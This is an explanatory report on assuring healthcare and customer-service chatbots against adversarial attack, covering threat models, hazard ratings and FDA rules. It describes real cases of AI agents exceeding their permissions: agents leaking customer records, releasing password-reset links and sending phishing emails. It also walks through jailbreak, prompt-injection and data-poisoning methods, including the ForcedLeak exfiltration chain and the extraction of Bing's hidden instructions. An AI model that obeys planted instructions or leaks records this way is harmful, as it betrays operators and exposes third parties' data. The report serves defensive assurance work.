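# Assuring language models in healthcare and customer-facing chatbots against adversarial attack

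## Language models in clinics and customer service, and how they can be attacked

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developer trains it to do this on a very large collection of writing, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on such models. Patients ask them about symptoms, clinicians use them to look up treatments and draft notes, and shops, banks and airlines use them to answer customers.

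People can also make these systems fail on purpose. An *adversarial input* is one that someone chooses in order to make a model fail. *Adversarial robustness* is the degree to which a system keeps behaving correctly when given such inputs. Anyone who wants to deploy a language model for patients or customers, or who must decide whether someone else may, needs to know how robust the system is and how far to trust the evidence for that. Good evidence is hard to get, mostly because of how the models work.

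### What is in use

The most common medical use of language models, members of the public asking a general chatbot health questions, is probably also the least supervised. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a share of 34%, which is roughly consistent because it includes everyone who ever uses chatbots for any of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults told Pew that they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The last use is the worrying one, because a wrong answer can keep a person away from the clinician who would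 have caught it. Only 5% of users called the information unhelpful, but 44% of adults told KFF that they are not confident they can tell true health information from false when it comes from a chatbot.

The companies' own counts are much larger because they are worldwide. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported in January that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare, and that one in four of its 800 million or more regular users, or about 200 million people, did so each week. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) put the weekly figure at over 230 million in June. By late July the company's figure was over 300 million, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT can now connect to your Apple Health data*. There is no obvious way for anyone outside OpenAI to check these numbers. The wording also changes between statements, from "healthcare"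 to "health and wellness", so some of the increase of 70 million in five weeks may come from a change in what OpenAI counted.

Products built for patients are newer. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* describes three launches in January 2026. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which answers questions from a patient's own records. Anthropic released Claude for Healthcare, a set of tools for clinicians and patients that can summarise a medical history and explain test results. Amazon One Medical added an assistant that uses the patient's record and connects the patient to clinical care when symptoms look urgent. In July, OpenAI began a wider release to US users, who can link medical records and Apple Health data (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Many patients share their medical information without a formal link. Flashman's *The weakest link in AI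 health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* describes patients in Britain pasting diagnoses, test results and medication lists into commercial chatbots. These uses make an attack more serious, because a system that holds medical records can leak them.

Clinicians also use their own tools, which polls of the public do not count. *Clinical decision support* is software that suggests diagnoses or treatments, or warns of a problem, while the clinician decides. Note-writing tools turn a recorded consultation into a draft for the patient's file. ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, ranked the use of AI in diagnosis first among its annual patient safety concerns, and its *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026) notes that more healthcare organisations now rely on AI to interpret symptoms and clinical data. It is less clear how often such tools go wrong. In August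 ECRI (2026) called for more data on AI errors in patient care and expanded its problem reporting network to collect and investigate them.

Customer service chatbots handle orders, bookings, refunds and complaints, and some can take actions as well as answer questions. This report covers them alongside clinical models because both are built the same way and have the same weaknesses. Their uses also overlap, since a pharmacy's delivery chatbot will eventually be asked about a missed dose.

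ECRI publishes a separate annual list of health technology hazards, and for 2026 the misuse of AI chatbots came first, ahead of sudden loss of access to electronic records and of falsified medical products. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* says that general chatbots are neither regulated as medical devices nor validated for healthcare, and that clinicians use them anyway. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI deliberately tested only commonly available chatbots and left out tools designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether the specialised products are safer. It also concerns bad answers to honest questions, and the item that names security, at number eight, is about old medical devices.

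### How a deployed system is put together

Companies rarely give the public access to a language model on its own. Suppose a patient tells a clinic's chat assistant that she wants to move her blood test from Thursday to Friday, and asks whether to take her tablets on the morning of the test.

Her message may first pass through an *input filter*, a smaller model or rule that classifies messages before the main model answers them and can stop abuse or obvious attacks. A program then assembles the text for the main model. It starts with the instructions of the *operator*, the organisation that deploys the system. Here the operator is the clinic, which might instruct the model to stay polite, keep to clinic business and never advise a change of dose. Next, the program searches the clinic's leaflets and the patient's file for relevant passages and adds them, a step called *retrieval*. It adds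 the patient's message last.

The model now continues the text. It may produce a reply or a request, in an agreed format, to use a *tool*, here the booking system. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again. An *output filter* checks the draft reply before the patient sees it.

What matters for security is the form in which all this reaches the model. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and lines them up in one sequence. The clinic's instructions, the leaflet, the file and the patient's message all sit in that sequence. At each step the model calculates

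P(next token | all the tokens so far)

and nothing in that expression records who wrote which token. Developers do insert markers to show where the operator's part ends and the patient's begins, and they train models to give the operator's part priority. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the priority is a tendency that training has produced. It usually holds. No mechanism enforces it.

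SQL injection is an older attack on websites that pass what a visitor types to a database in a query language called SQL. If the site is carelessly written, an attacker can type a fragment of SQL into a form and have the database run it. Programmers can fix this permanently with a *parameterised query*, which passes the visitor's text separately so that the database engine can never treat it as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent fix because they have no separate channel for data. Markers and special training try to make models distinguish instructions from data, but the underlying technology does not separate them. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, and that operators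 should plan to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. His argument is based on how current models are designed. It is not a proof, and it does not rule out a future design that separates instructions from data.

David C prefers to think of the model as a *confused deputy*, the security term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges can steer. In the clinic, the model has access to the booking system. If text in a letter in the patient's file can direct the model, the letter's writer, who has no such access, in effect gains it.

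### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoned data

A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer or operator has forbidden. Suppose a florist's service bot has instructions not to write poetry. A customer asks it to write a comedy scene in which a shop assistant recites a sonnet about lilies, and the bot complies. This does the florist no harm, but a user can also frame a request for dangerous medical advice as fiction.

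*Prompt injection* means getting a model to act against the wishes of its operator or user by inserting instructions into the text it reads. It is *direct* when the attacker types the instructions into the chat. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* recounts how a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, told Microsoft's Bing Chat to disregard its earlier instructions and report what was at the start of its text, which led it to reveal Microsoft's hidden instructions. If Microsoft had forbidden that disclosure, Liu's message was also a jailbreak, because "jailbreak" refers to the result, forbidden output, and "injection" to the method. The terms overlap, and writers draw the line between them in different places.

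Prompt injection is *indirect* when the instructions arrive through a document, image, web page or altered message. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line of text in their CV instructing the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system, and the recruiter sees nothing odd on the page. In a clinic, the instructions could arrive in a referral letter or scanned form, which an input filter that checks only what the patient types would miss.

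*Data poisoning* is tampering with training or fine-tuning data, before anyone uses the system, so that the finished model misbehaves. (*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples to fit a model to a particular job.) For example, someone might add conversations to the florist's fine-tuning data in which every answer about tulips recommends one brand of vase. The finished bot would behave normally until a customer mentioned tulips, so a tester who asked only about roses would find nothing wrong. The florist could not reliably fix this by rewriting the bot's instructions, because the tampering would have changed the numbers inside the model that training sets.

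### Why good average accuracy does not show robustness

Language models also make many mistakes when no one is attacking them. ECRI asked a chatbot whether a surgical team could place an electrosurgical return electrode, the pad that carries current safely out of the patient's body, over the shoulder blade. The question was straightforward, but the chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which would have put the patient at risk of burns. The frequency of such ordinary errors depends on what people normally ask, so a tester can estimate it by sampling normal questions and counting the wrong answers.

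Adversarial failures depend on someone's effort to cause them. Average accuracy is the probability of a correct answer to a question drawn at random from those users ordinarily ask. Robustness concerns every message an attacker could send, and attackers choose their messages deliberately. Suppose a clinic's assistant answers 9,990 of 10,000 test questions correctly, and all ten failures involve messages with some odd feature, such as a passage laid out like an official notice. Patients almost never write that way, but an attacker who has noticed the pattern will use it every time. The *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful output defined in advance, could then be close to 100% for a system with 99.9% accuracy. Because such messages are so rare among honest patients, the test could easily have included none, and the system would have had a perfect score.

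An attack success rate is a better measure for this purpose, but it only covers the attacks that were tested. A system that resists last year's published attacks may still fail against a new one. Reports should therefore give the rate alongside a *threat model*, a description of who might attack, what they can access and what they want. This matters because a supplier with access to the training data can attack in ways that a stranger using the chat window usually cannot.

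Errors and attacks can be hard to tell apart in practice. A frightened patient might reword her question until the chatbot gives the answer she hoped for. She means no harm, but she may find the same weakness an attacker would.

### What assurance means, and why language makes it hard

In engineering, *assurance* means giving people who did not build a system good grounds to believe that it is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers start with a claim that could turn out false, for example that nobody using the clinic's chat window can get the assistant to advise a change of dose. They gather evidence from tests, design documents and records of use, and explain why it supports the claim and what they are assuming. Someone with no stake in the launch then looks for flaws. The written result is an *assurance case*, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence,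 that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. A system can be safe without one, but people outside the team that built it would have little reason to believe so.

For some devices, testing can provide nearly complete evidence. A drug pump that accepts rates from 0.1 to 999.9 millilitres an hour in steps of 0.1 has 9,999 possible settings, and a machine can try every one. A language model accepts too many possible messages to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 20 possible messages that are just 20 tokens long, or roughly a 1 followed by 94 zeros. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to test. A single request with ten places where the writer can choose among four wordings has more than a million versions. David C makes the same point about filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase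 the request.

*Formal verification* can sometimes replace testing with a mathematical proof that a network gives the required output for every input in a defined region. For a small network that classifies images, the region might be every version of a given scan in which each pixel's brightness changes by at most a small amount. Defining such a region for a sentence is much harder. One option is to draw a region around the sentence's *embedding*, the list of numbers a model uses to represent it. But that region can contain points that match no sentence, and it can leave out a rewording that any reader would call equivalent, so a valid proof might still not cover an attack that uses such a rewording.

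The *assurance gap* is the difference between the evidence needed to justify a safety claim and the evidence produced. Suppose the imaginary clinic claims that its assistant is safe against manipulation. Its evidence is a high score on medical exam questions and a record of fifty failed attacks, all typed into the chat window by the supplier's own staff. The clinic has no evidence about attacks through letters in the patient's file or through the training data, and nobody independent has reviewed any of it. It could narrow the gap by testing more or by claiming less. For example, it would have less to prove if it disconnected the booking system and kept outside documents away from the model.

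## Defining the use, the possible harms and the likely attackers

A claim that a chatbot is "safe against manipulation" is too vague to test until the operator has written down what the system is for, what harm it could do, and who might want to cause that harm. Two imaginary systems will serve as examples: a pharmacy chain's chatbot that advises patients on their medicines, and an airline's service bot that can look up bookings and promise refunds.

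### Writing down the intended use

An intended-use statement should cover the users, the tasks, what the system may read and do, and what it must leave to a person. The pharmacy might write that its chatbot answers questions from adult customers about medicines a clinician has prescribed for them. The chatbot can read the approved leaflets and the customer's medicine list. It does not diagnose, recommend a new medicine or change a dose, and it transfers customers to a pharmacist if they mention an overdose, a pregnancy or thoughts of suicide.

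The pharmacy must later show that each phrase is true. If the users are adults, it needs a way to know their age. If the chatbot reads only the customer's own list, the pharmacy needs a way to establish who the customer is. It also needs a pharmacist on duty overnight.

The airline might write that its bot explains fares and rules, looks up a booking for anyone who gives the reference and surname, and promises refunds of up to £200 where the fare rules allow them. Staff decide on larger refunds.

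Neither statement stops people from using the chatbot for something else. Many people already ask chatbots what is causing their symptoms, so some of the pharmacy's customers will too. The pharmacy should list such uses as foreseeable misuse and decide how the chatbot should respond.

A Canadian small-claims case suggests that telling customers to check a bot's answers elsewhere does little to reduce an operator's responsibilities. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within days, but the airline refused.

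In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. He understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada is responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

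This was an ordinary error, not an attack, because Moffatt had asked an honest question. The chatbot may not have been a language model, because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind it used. The ruling also has modest legal weight. Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), calls it an incremental development of law that had dealt with pre-programmed tools, and Business Law Today points out that a tribunal's decision is not a court's. Still, any company in the airline's position should now list "the bot promises something we don't offer" as a possible harm and note that the company itself would bear the cost.

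### Listing hazards and rating their severity

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm. To list hazards, the operator can go through everything the system says or does and ask what would happen if it were wrong, missing, or meant for somebody else. The pharmacy's chatbot could approve a dangerous dose, overlook an interaction between two medicines, miss an overdose, or show a patient's medicine list to her partner. The airline's bot could invent a refund, pay one to a stranger, or reveal when a customer will be away from home.

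It's best to list the possible harms before thinking about attackers. A wrong dose does a patient the same harm whether the model made a mistake or someone manipulated it, and a team that starts with famous attacks tends to list only what those attacks achieved.

The next step is to rate each hazard by the worst outcome that could plausibly follow. Both imaginary operators could use the same four levels:

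- Minor: annoyance, embarrassment, or a small loss that is easy to put right.
- Moderate: a loss of money or privacy that one person has to work to put right.
- Serious: an injury that needs treatment, or a loss of money or privacy for many people.
- Critical: death or permanent injury.

Putting injuries and leaked records on one scale is a matter of judgement, and some organisations will prefer to keep two. Even purely medical harms can be hard to rank. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) describes a study led by Suh Jun-gyo, Jun Tae-joon and Lee Ro-woon, which tested chatbots on 12 clinical scenarios at three levels of risk. The team rated recommending herbal remedies in place of approved treatment as medium risk for people with chronic illnesses such as diabetes. The high level covered herbal remedies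 for patients with cancer or active bleeding, and drugs that can suppress breathing for patients with respiratory disease. The critical level was for unsuitable drugs in pregnancy. Another panel might also have rated the drugs that suppress breathing as critical, because they can kill a patient with respiratory disease. Two clinicians should rate the hazards separately and record where they disagree.

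Severity is only half of a risk rating. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also takes account of how probable the harm is. Samples of normal use won't show this for attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a manipulation works twice in a hundred attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes a hundred of them succeeds at least once with probability

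1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

so a 2% success rate is little comfort if the airline's bot allows unlimited chats. What the operator can judge is who has the access to try, how much effort it takes, and what they would get out of it. That is the job of the threat model.

### Who might attack

#### The user

A user can send any message, as often as the operator allows. In December 2023 visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership, noticed that its ChatGPT-based bot would do things unrelated to cars. Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* describes how one of them, a programmer, got it to write working code. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, another visitor, Chris Bakke, instructed the bot to agree with everything he said and to describe each reply as a binding offer. He then proposed to pay one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the bot accepted. This was a deliberate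 direct prompt injection attack, though evidently meant as a joke. Futurism reports that the offer was rescinded. The reasoning in *Moffatt* would probably not help such a buyer, because Moffatt won on the ground that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot, and a buyer cannot reasonably rely on a promise he dictated himself.

The case of DPD, a British parcel firm, is harder to classify. In January 2024, a customer who could not find a parcel asked DPD's chatbot for a poem criticising the company and then asked it to swear, and it did both, according to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026). DPD told the press that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and it disabled the AI part of the service (Fortune, 2024). If that account is right, the customer carried out a mild jailbreak on a bot that an ordinary error had just weakened.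 DPD would have needed to fix that error as well as make the bot more resistant to jailbreaks.

A threat model based on viral screenshots can include attacks that never happened. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* looked into posts claiming that users had turned McDonald's support bot into a free programming assistant. A source familiar with the matter said that an internal investigation found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fraudulent. Chipotle said that a similar post about its own bot was Photoshopped and that the bot does not use generative AI.

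Users can also do damage. Fisher (2025) describes a demonstration in which Cybernews researchers sent Lena, Lenovo's customer service assistant, a single message of about 400 characters and captured the session cookies of Lenovo's human support agents. A session cookie keeps a person logged in, so anyone who steals one can enter the support system without a password and read other customers' chats. In a more recent demonstration, Rein Security claims to have run its own code on the systems behind a retailer's shopping assistant, using only the interface that shoppers use. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports that, according to Rein, the retailer had not fixed the flaws by 16 July 2026, four months after hearing of them.

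#### A third party who plants text

This attacker uses indirect prompt injection, so he doesn't need to open the chat window. The best documented customer-service example is ForcedLeak, a flaw that the security company Noma found in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Companies keep customer records in Salesforce, and many have a public web form where visitors can leave their contact details and describe what they want.

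*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how Noma's researchers put instructions in the description field of an enquiry. The field was long enough for several steps, and Salesforce stored the text as customer data. Later an employee asked Agentforce an ordinary question about the enquiry. The model followed the stored instructions along with the employee's request and gathered other customers' records. It then produced a request for an image from an outside web address, with the stolen data in the address. Salesforce allowed such requests only to approved domains, but one of these had expired, so anyone could buy it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 for the flaw.

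Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025, and on 8 September Salesforce began blocking Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses. This limited where stolen data could go but did not stop the model from following instructions entered in a form. Within months, Capsule Security had found flaws in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that let attackers extract company data through public forms, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026). Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the Salesforce data was sent out by email. Salesforce and Microsoft have since issued patches.

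Vendors do not always accept that a vulnerability needs patching. Aaron Costello of AppOmni planted an instruction in a support ticket on ServiceNow, a platform for handling such tickets. The agent that read the ticket followed the instruction and used other agents, which had permission to read customer records and send email, to finish the task. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow told him the system was working as designed, although it warned its customers of the risk. An operator that relies on its vendor's list of known vulnerabilities would have missed this one.

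Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and most of the companies involved sell protection against them. The demonstrations are good evidence that an outsider can carry out such attacks, but they do not show how often criminals have done so.

#### Someone who alters messages in transit

Encryption normally protects a message between the patient's phone and the operator's server, so an attacker who wants to change it has to do so at one end. On the patient's side, he could use a malicious browser extension that adds words to each question before it is sent. The Korean team tested a version of this attack, with instructions hidden in the user interface, to make models recommend harmful drugs to pregnant patients. On the operator's side, the attacker could break into the platform that runs the chatbot. If he changes a reply after the output filter has checked it, the filter won't catch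 the change, and the operator's log may contain a good answer that the patient never received.

Varonis, a security company, found a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for building chatbots. Someone with permission to edit one chatbot could insert malicious code into a part of it that runs custom Python. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) explains that all the chatbots in a project ran their custom code in one shared environment with excessive privileges, so an attacker who controlled one might have been able to control the rest. The attacker could read conversations unnoticed and write to customers in the bot's name, for example to ask for passwords or insurance details. Healthcare assistants also run on the platform, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Google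 has fixed the flaw, and neither company knows of anyone having used it. The flaw was in ordinary code, so training the model would not have prevented an attack.

#### A supplier of data or models

Most operators buy their model rather than train it, and may also buy fine-tuning data, a drug reference database and regular updates. A dishonest supplier, or one dishonest employee there, could tamper with any of these, for instance by giving the model a hidden trigger to use later. None of the incidents in this section involved such a supplier. But the DPD update, if the company's account is right, shows how quickly an update can change what customers see. A malicious change could arrive by the same route and would reach every user at once.

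#### A dishonest operator

The operator can also cause harm, because it writes the model's instructions and sets its filters. A pharmacy could instruct its chatbot to recommend products that patients don't need, and an airline could instruct its chatbot not to mention refunds unless the customer names the exact rule. Both chatbots would be working as their operators intended, so they would pass a test of whether they follow their instructions.

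The operator also keeps the logs and usually pays for the testing. Nothing in *Moffatt* suggests dishonesty, but the case shows why it matters who holds the evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline described its tariff without producing the relevant part and offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure. A customer without a screenshot would have found the claim much harder to prove. An assessor who treats the operator as a possible attacker needs records that the operator cannot edit.

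### The two examples side by side

The table covers the five attackers for each of the two systems, based on the system's intended-use statement. The ratings are for the worst plausible outcome before any safeguards are applied.

| Attacker | Pharmacy's medicines chatbot | Airline's service bot |
|---|---|---|
| User | Can send any message and see the record for his login. Gains approval for a dose he wants, or a relative's medicine list if he has her password. Victims: himself, the relative, anyone he gives medicine to. Critical. | Can send any message and quote any booking reference he has found. Gains refunds of up to £200 or a stranger's travel dates. Victims: the airline, the stranger. Moderate. |
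| Third party who plants text | Can write to a leaflet, letter or web page that the chatbot retrieves. Gains sales of a product, or patients' records. Victims: every patient whose question brings up the text. Critical. | Can write to a special-request field or a partner hotel's page. Gains customer data to use in fraud. Victims: customers, then the airline. Serious. |
| Someone who alters messages | Can change the question or the answer. Gains medical secrets, or the power to injure a chosen person. Victims: patients on the affected phone or platform. Critical. | Can change the question or the answer. Gains passwords and card details. Victims: customers. Serious. |
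| Supplier | Can change the model, its training data or the drug reference. Gains favour for a brand, or a trigger for later use. Victims: potentially all patients. Critical. | Can change the model or its training data. Gains a trigger that releases refunds or records. Victims: the airline and its customers. Serious. |
| Dishonest operator | Can change instructions, filters and logs. Gains sales of unnecessary products. Victims: patients, who may also delay proper treatment. Serious. | Can change instructions, filters and logs. Gains the refunds that customers never claim. Victims: customers. Serious. |

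Four of the pharmacy's five ratings are critical, because bad advice can injure a patient without any further failure. The pharmacy therefore can't use severity to decide where to start and has to look at access and effort. The user has the easiest access and the most chances to retry. Planted text takes more preparation but could reach many patients before anyone noticed. The airline has more to gain from changing what its bot can do.

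### How tools and permissions change the rating

Suppose the airline's bot can only answer from public web pages. An attacker can make it say something silly and post the screenshot, which is a minor harm. An honest customer who believes a false answer may lose a few hundred dollars, as Moffatt did, which is a moderate harm.

Now suppose the bot can also look up bookings. The airline could have the booking system check the reference and surname and return only the matching record. A manipulated model could then reveal only one traveller's details, and only to someone who already had her reference. Alternatively, the airline could give the bot a login that searches every booking and instruct the model to show one at a time. A single successful injection could then expose every booking, which raises the rating from moderate to serious even though the model and the attack are the same. Tenable's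 *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* shows the second design failing in a test agent, where a simple injection made the agent disclose several customers' records against its instructions and opened the way to financial fraud.

A chatbot with permission to act can cause harms that a leak could not. The £200 limit applies to each refund, so an attacker who obtains 500 refunds has taken £100,000. Even a feature as simple as emailing customers a transcript of their chat can be exploited. Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti tested chatbots with this feature. By forging the sender's address on an email and typing an instruction into the chat, he got a bot to use the company's own trusted address to send what was in effect a phishing message, a fraudulent email meant to trick its recipient. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*,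 reports that De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards for such findings, which suggests that the companies considered them real. His tests were also attacks, though he aimed to get the flaws fixed.

In the largest recent case, criminals exploited an AI support assistant that Meta had introduced in March 2026 to help people locked out of their Instagram accounts. The attackers used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to appear to be near the account's owner. They then asked the assistant to link the account to their own email address, and it sent them a password reset link. Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected between 17 April and 31 May, when Meta discovered the problem. Meta told users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that the bug "may have enabled" someone to enter their accounts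 and see direct messages and dates of birth, so the total may include accounts that nobody entered.

Reports differ on what went wrong. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* treats it as prompt injection and as a case of the confused deputy, because the assistant could do things its user could not. Meta's lawyer Amber Hannah, quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), wrote that the tool worked as intended and that separate code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. The Decoder also reported that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login code that some users need, while Hannah wrote that they could enter only accounts without it. Meta has an interest in its version, but it gave that version in a formal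 breach notice.

If Meta is right, a model that resisted every known injection would have made no difference. The fix was to have ordinary software compare two email addresses before sending a link. A hazard analysis of what the assistant could change, and for whom, would have had a good chance of finding the missing check, while testing only the model's replies could easily have missed it.

Tools affect the medicines chatbot differently. Its worst outcome is critical even without tools, so a new permission can't raise the severity. It can make injury more likely, though. Suppose the pharmacy lets the chatbot renew prescriptions, as a pilot in Utah does. Without that permission, a patient who received bad advice would still have to obtain the medicine, and a pharmacist might ask questions. If the renewal goes through without those questions, the same manipulation is much more likely to injure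 the patient.

### Does a user who tricks a bot harm only himself?

Some people object that the user shouldn't count as an attacker. He has to ignore a refusal and work to get round it, he can often find the same information with a search engine, and every extra restriction makes the bot less useful to honest people. The best-known cases support this, since nobody got a car for a dollar and DPD suffered only embarrassment. The objection seems mostly right for a competent adult who knows what he is asking for, when the answer affects nobody else.

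The argument from consent is much weaker for children. Few people would say that a 14-year-old who rewords a question until it works has given informed consent. According to Fast Company, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus once drafted ways for minors to buy alcohol illegally. The pharmacy's statement that its users are adults protects nobody unless their ages are checked.

People in crisis are a harder case, because they may be adults who insist that they know what they want. If someone who is thinking of suicide keeps asking how much of a medicine is dangerous, he is trying to get around a rule that exists to protect him, and his persistence is a reason for a pharmacist to step in. Similarly, a patient who is addicted to opioid painkillers has a strong motive to find wording that gets a higher dose approved, and he is likely to try harder as his need grows. In both cases the attacker is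 also the victim, and the operator's responsibility to him is greatest.

The objection fails completely for shared records. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* describes another demonstration, in which the security company Zenity made a customer-service agent release complete Salesforce records. The people in such records have no part in the conversation. Microsoft says this particular injection no longer works. The owners of the stolen Instagram accounts could have lost them without ever using Meta's assistant. In a pharmacy, the person at risk might be a woman whose partner uses her login to find out whether she takes contraceptives.

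For each hazard, the operator should ask who bears the harm and whether that person freely chose to risk it. The airline can then treat rude poems as a nuisance and spend its effort on the booking system. The pharmacy's decision is harder because it can't tell from a message whether an adult is curious, dependent or desperate. It could refuse every question about opioid doses, but most people who ask will be patients in pain with a valid prescription, and some of them would then guess the dose. The pharmacy therefore has to include "refuses a legitimate question" in its hazard list, with its own severity rating.

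## Finding out what law and standards require

An operator that has written its intended-use statement has most of the information it needs to work out which rules apply. Whether medical device law applies depends on what a product is for, so the same language model can be a regulated device in a pharmacy's medicines chatbot and ordinary software in an airline's service bot. The operator then needs to know whether each applicable rule covers deliberate attack, requires a test, and sets a passing result.

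### When a chatbot is a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. By law, a device includes any product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and software can qualify. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares companies' applications to FDA, quotes the agency's principle that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

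Congress has excluded some software for clinicians from the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that a function must meet to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, discharge summaries and clinical guidelines.
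- It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

A hospital assistant that reads a patient's record and lists approved asthma treatments, with the guideline behind each one, could meet all four criteria. It would become a device if it also interpreted the patient's chest X-ray. A tool for urgent decisions is also a device, because FDA thinks a hurried clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning and is more likely to accept the software's suggestion.

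None of these conditions addresses attackers, and the second raises a concern about indirect prompt injection. Taking discharge summaries as input helps keep a tool outside device regulation, but someone outside the hospital may have written them. The fourth condition gives some protection, since a clinician who opens the cited guideline may find that it doesn't support the recommendation. However, an attacker who can plant an instruction can also plant a false citation.

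The exclusion does not cover software for patients. FDA writes that functions that support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". The pharmacy's chatbot is therefore probably a device when it tells a customer whether she can take two medicines together. FDA may still not act, because it has older policies of not enforcing device rules against some low-risk software. The pharmacy would have to check each function against those policies and ask FDA about any that are unclear.

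FDA published a first revision of the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Lawyers disagree about how much the guidance changed that year. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a move towards a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, because FDA kept many of its existing policies.

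The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that offers a clinician a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. A clinician who sees one recommendation has nothing on the screen to compare it with, and so may be less likely to notice that someone has manipulated it.

### Wellness products and general chatbots

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on 6 January, covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. FDA does not intend to examine whether such products are devices or comply with device rules. A chatbot that coaches people to sleep better can qualify, and its maker may claim that good sleep habits help people live well with type 2 diabetes. The policy does not cover a product if its labelling, advertising, interface or functionality includes, for example, treatment guidance or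 prompts to take a specific clinical action. FDA warns that being covered does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

The term "functionality" is hard to apply to a chatbot. A sleep coach built on a general language model may give treatment advice if a user finds the right wording, even if its maker didn't intend it to. FDA doesn't explain whether a function that appears only after a jailbreak counts as functionality. A developer relying on the wellness policy would be wise to test whether the bot stays on its subject, though the policy doesn't require this.

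FDA notes in a document on digital mental health that most commercially available products are consumer wellness apps that it has neither reviewed nor authorised.

The FDA therefore usually does not review customer-service bots with no medical purpose, bots that only handle a clinic's appointments and other administration, low-risk wellness products, or clinicians' tools that meet all four conditions. It also usually does not review general chatbots such as ChatGPT, as long as their developers do not offer them for diagnosis or treatment, even though many people consult them about symptoms.

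### What FDA expects on security

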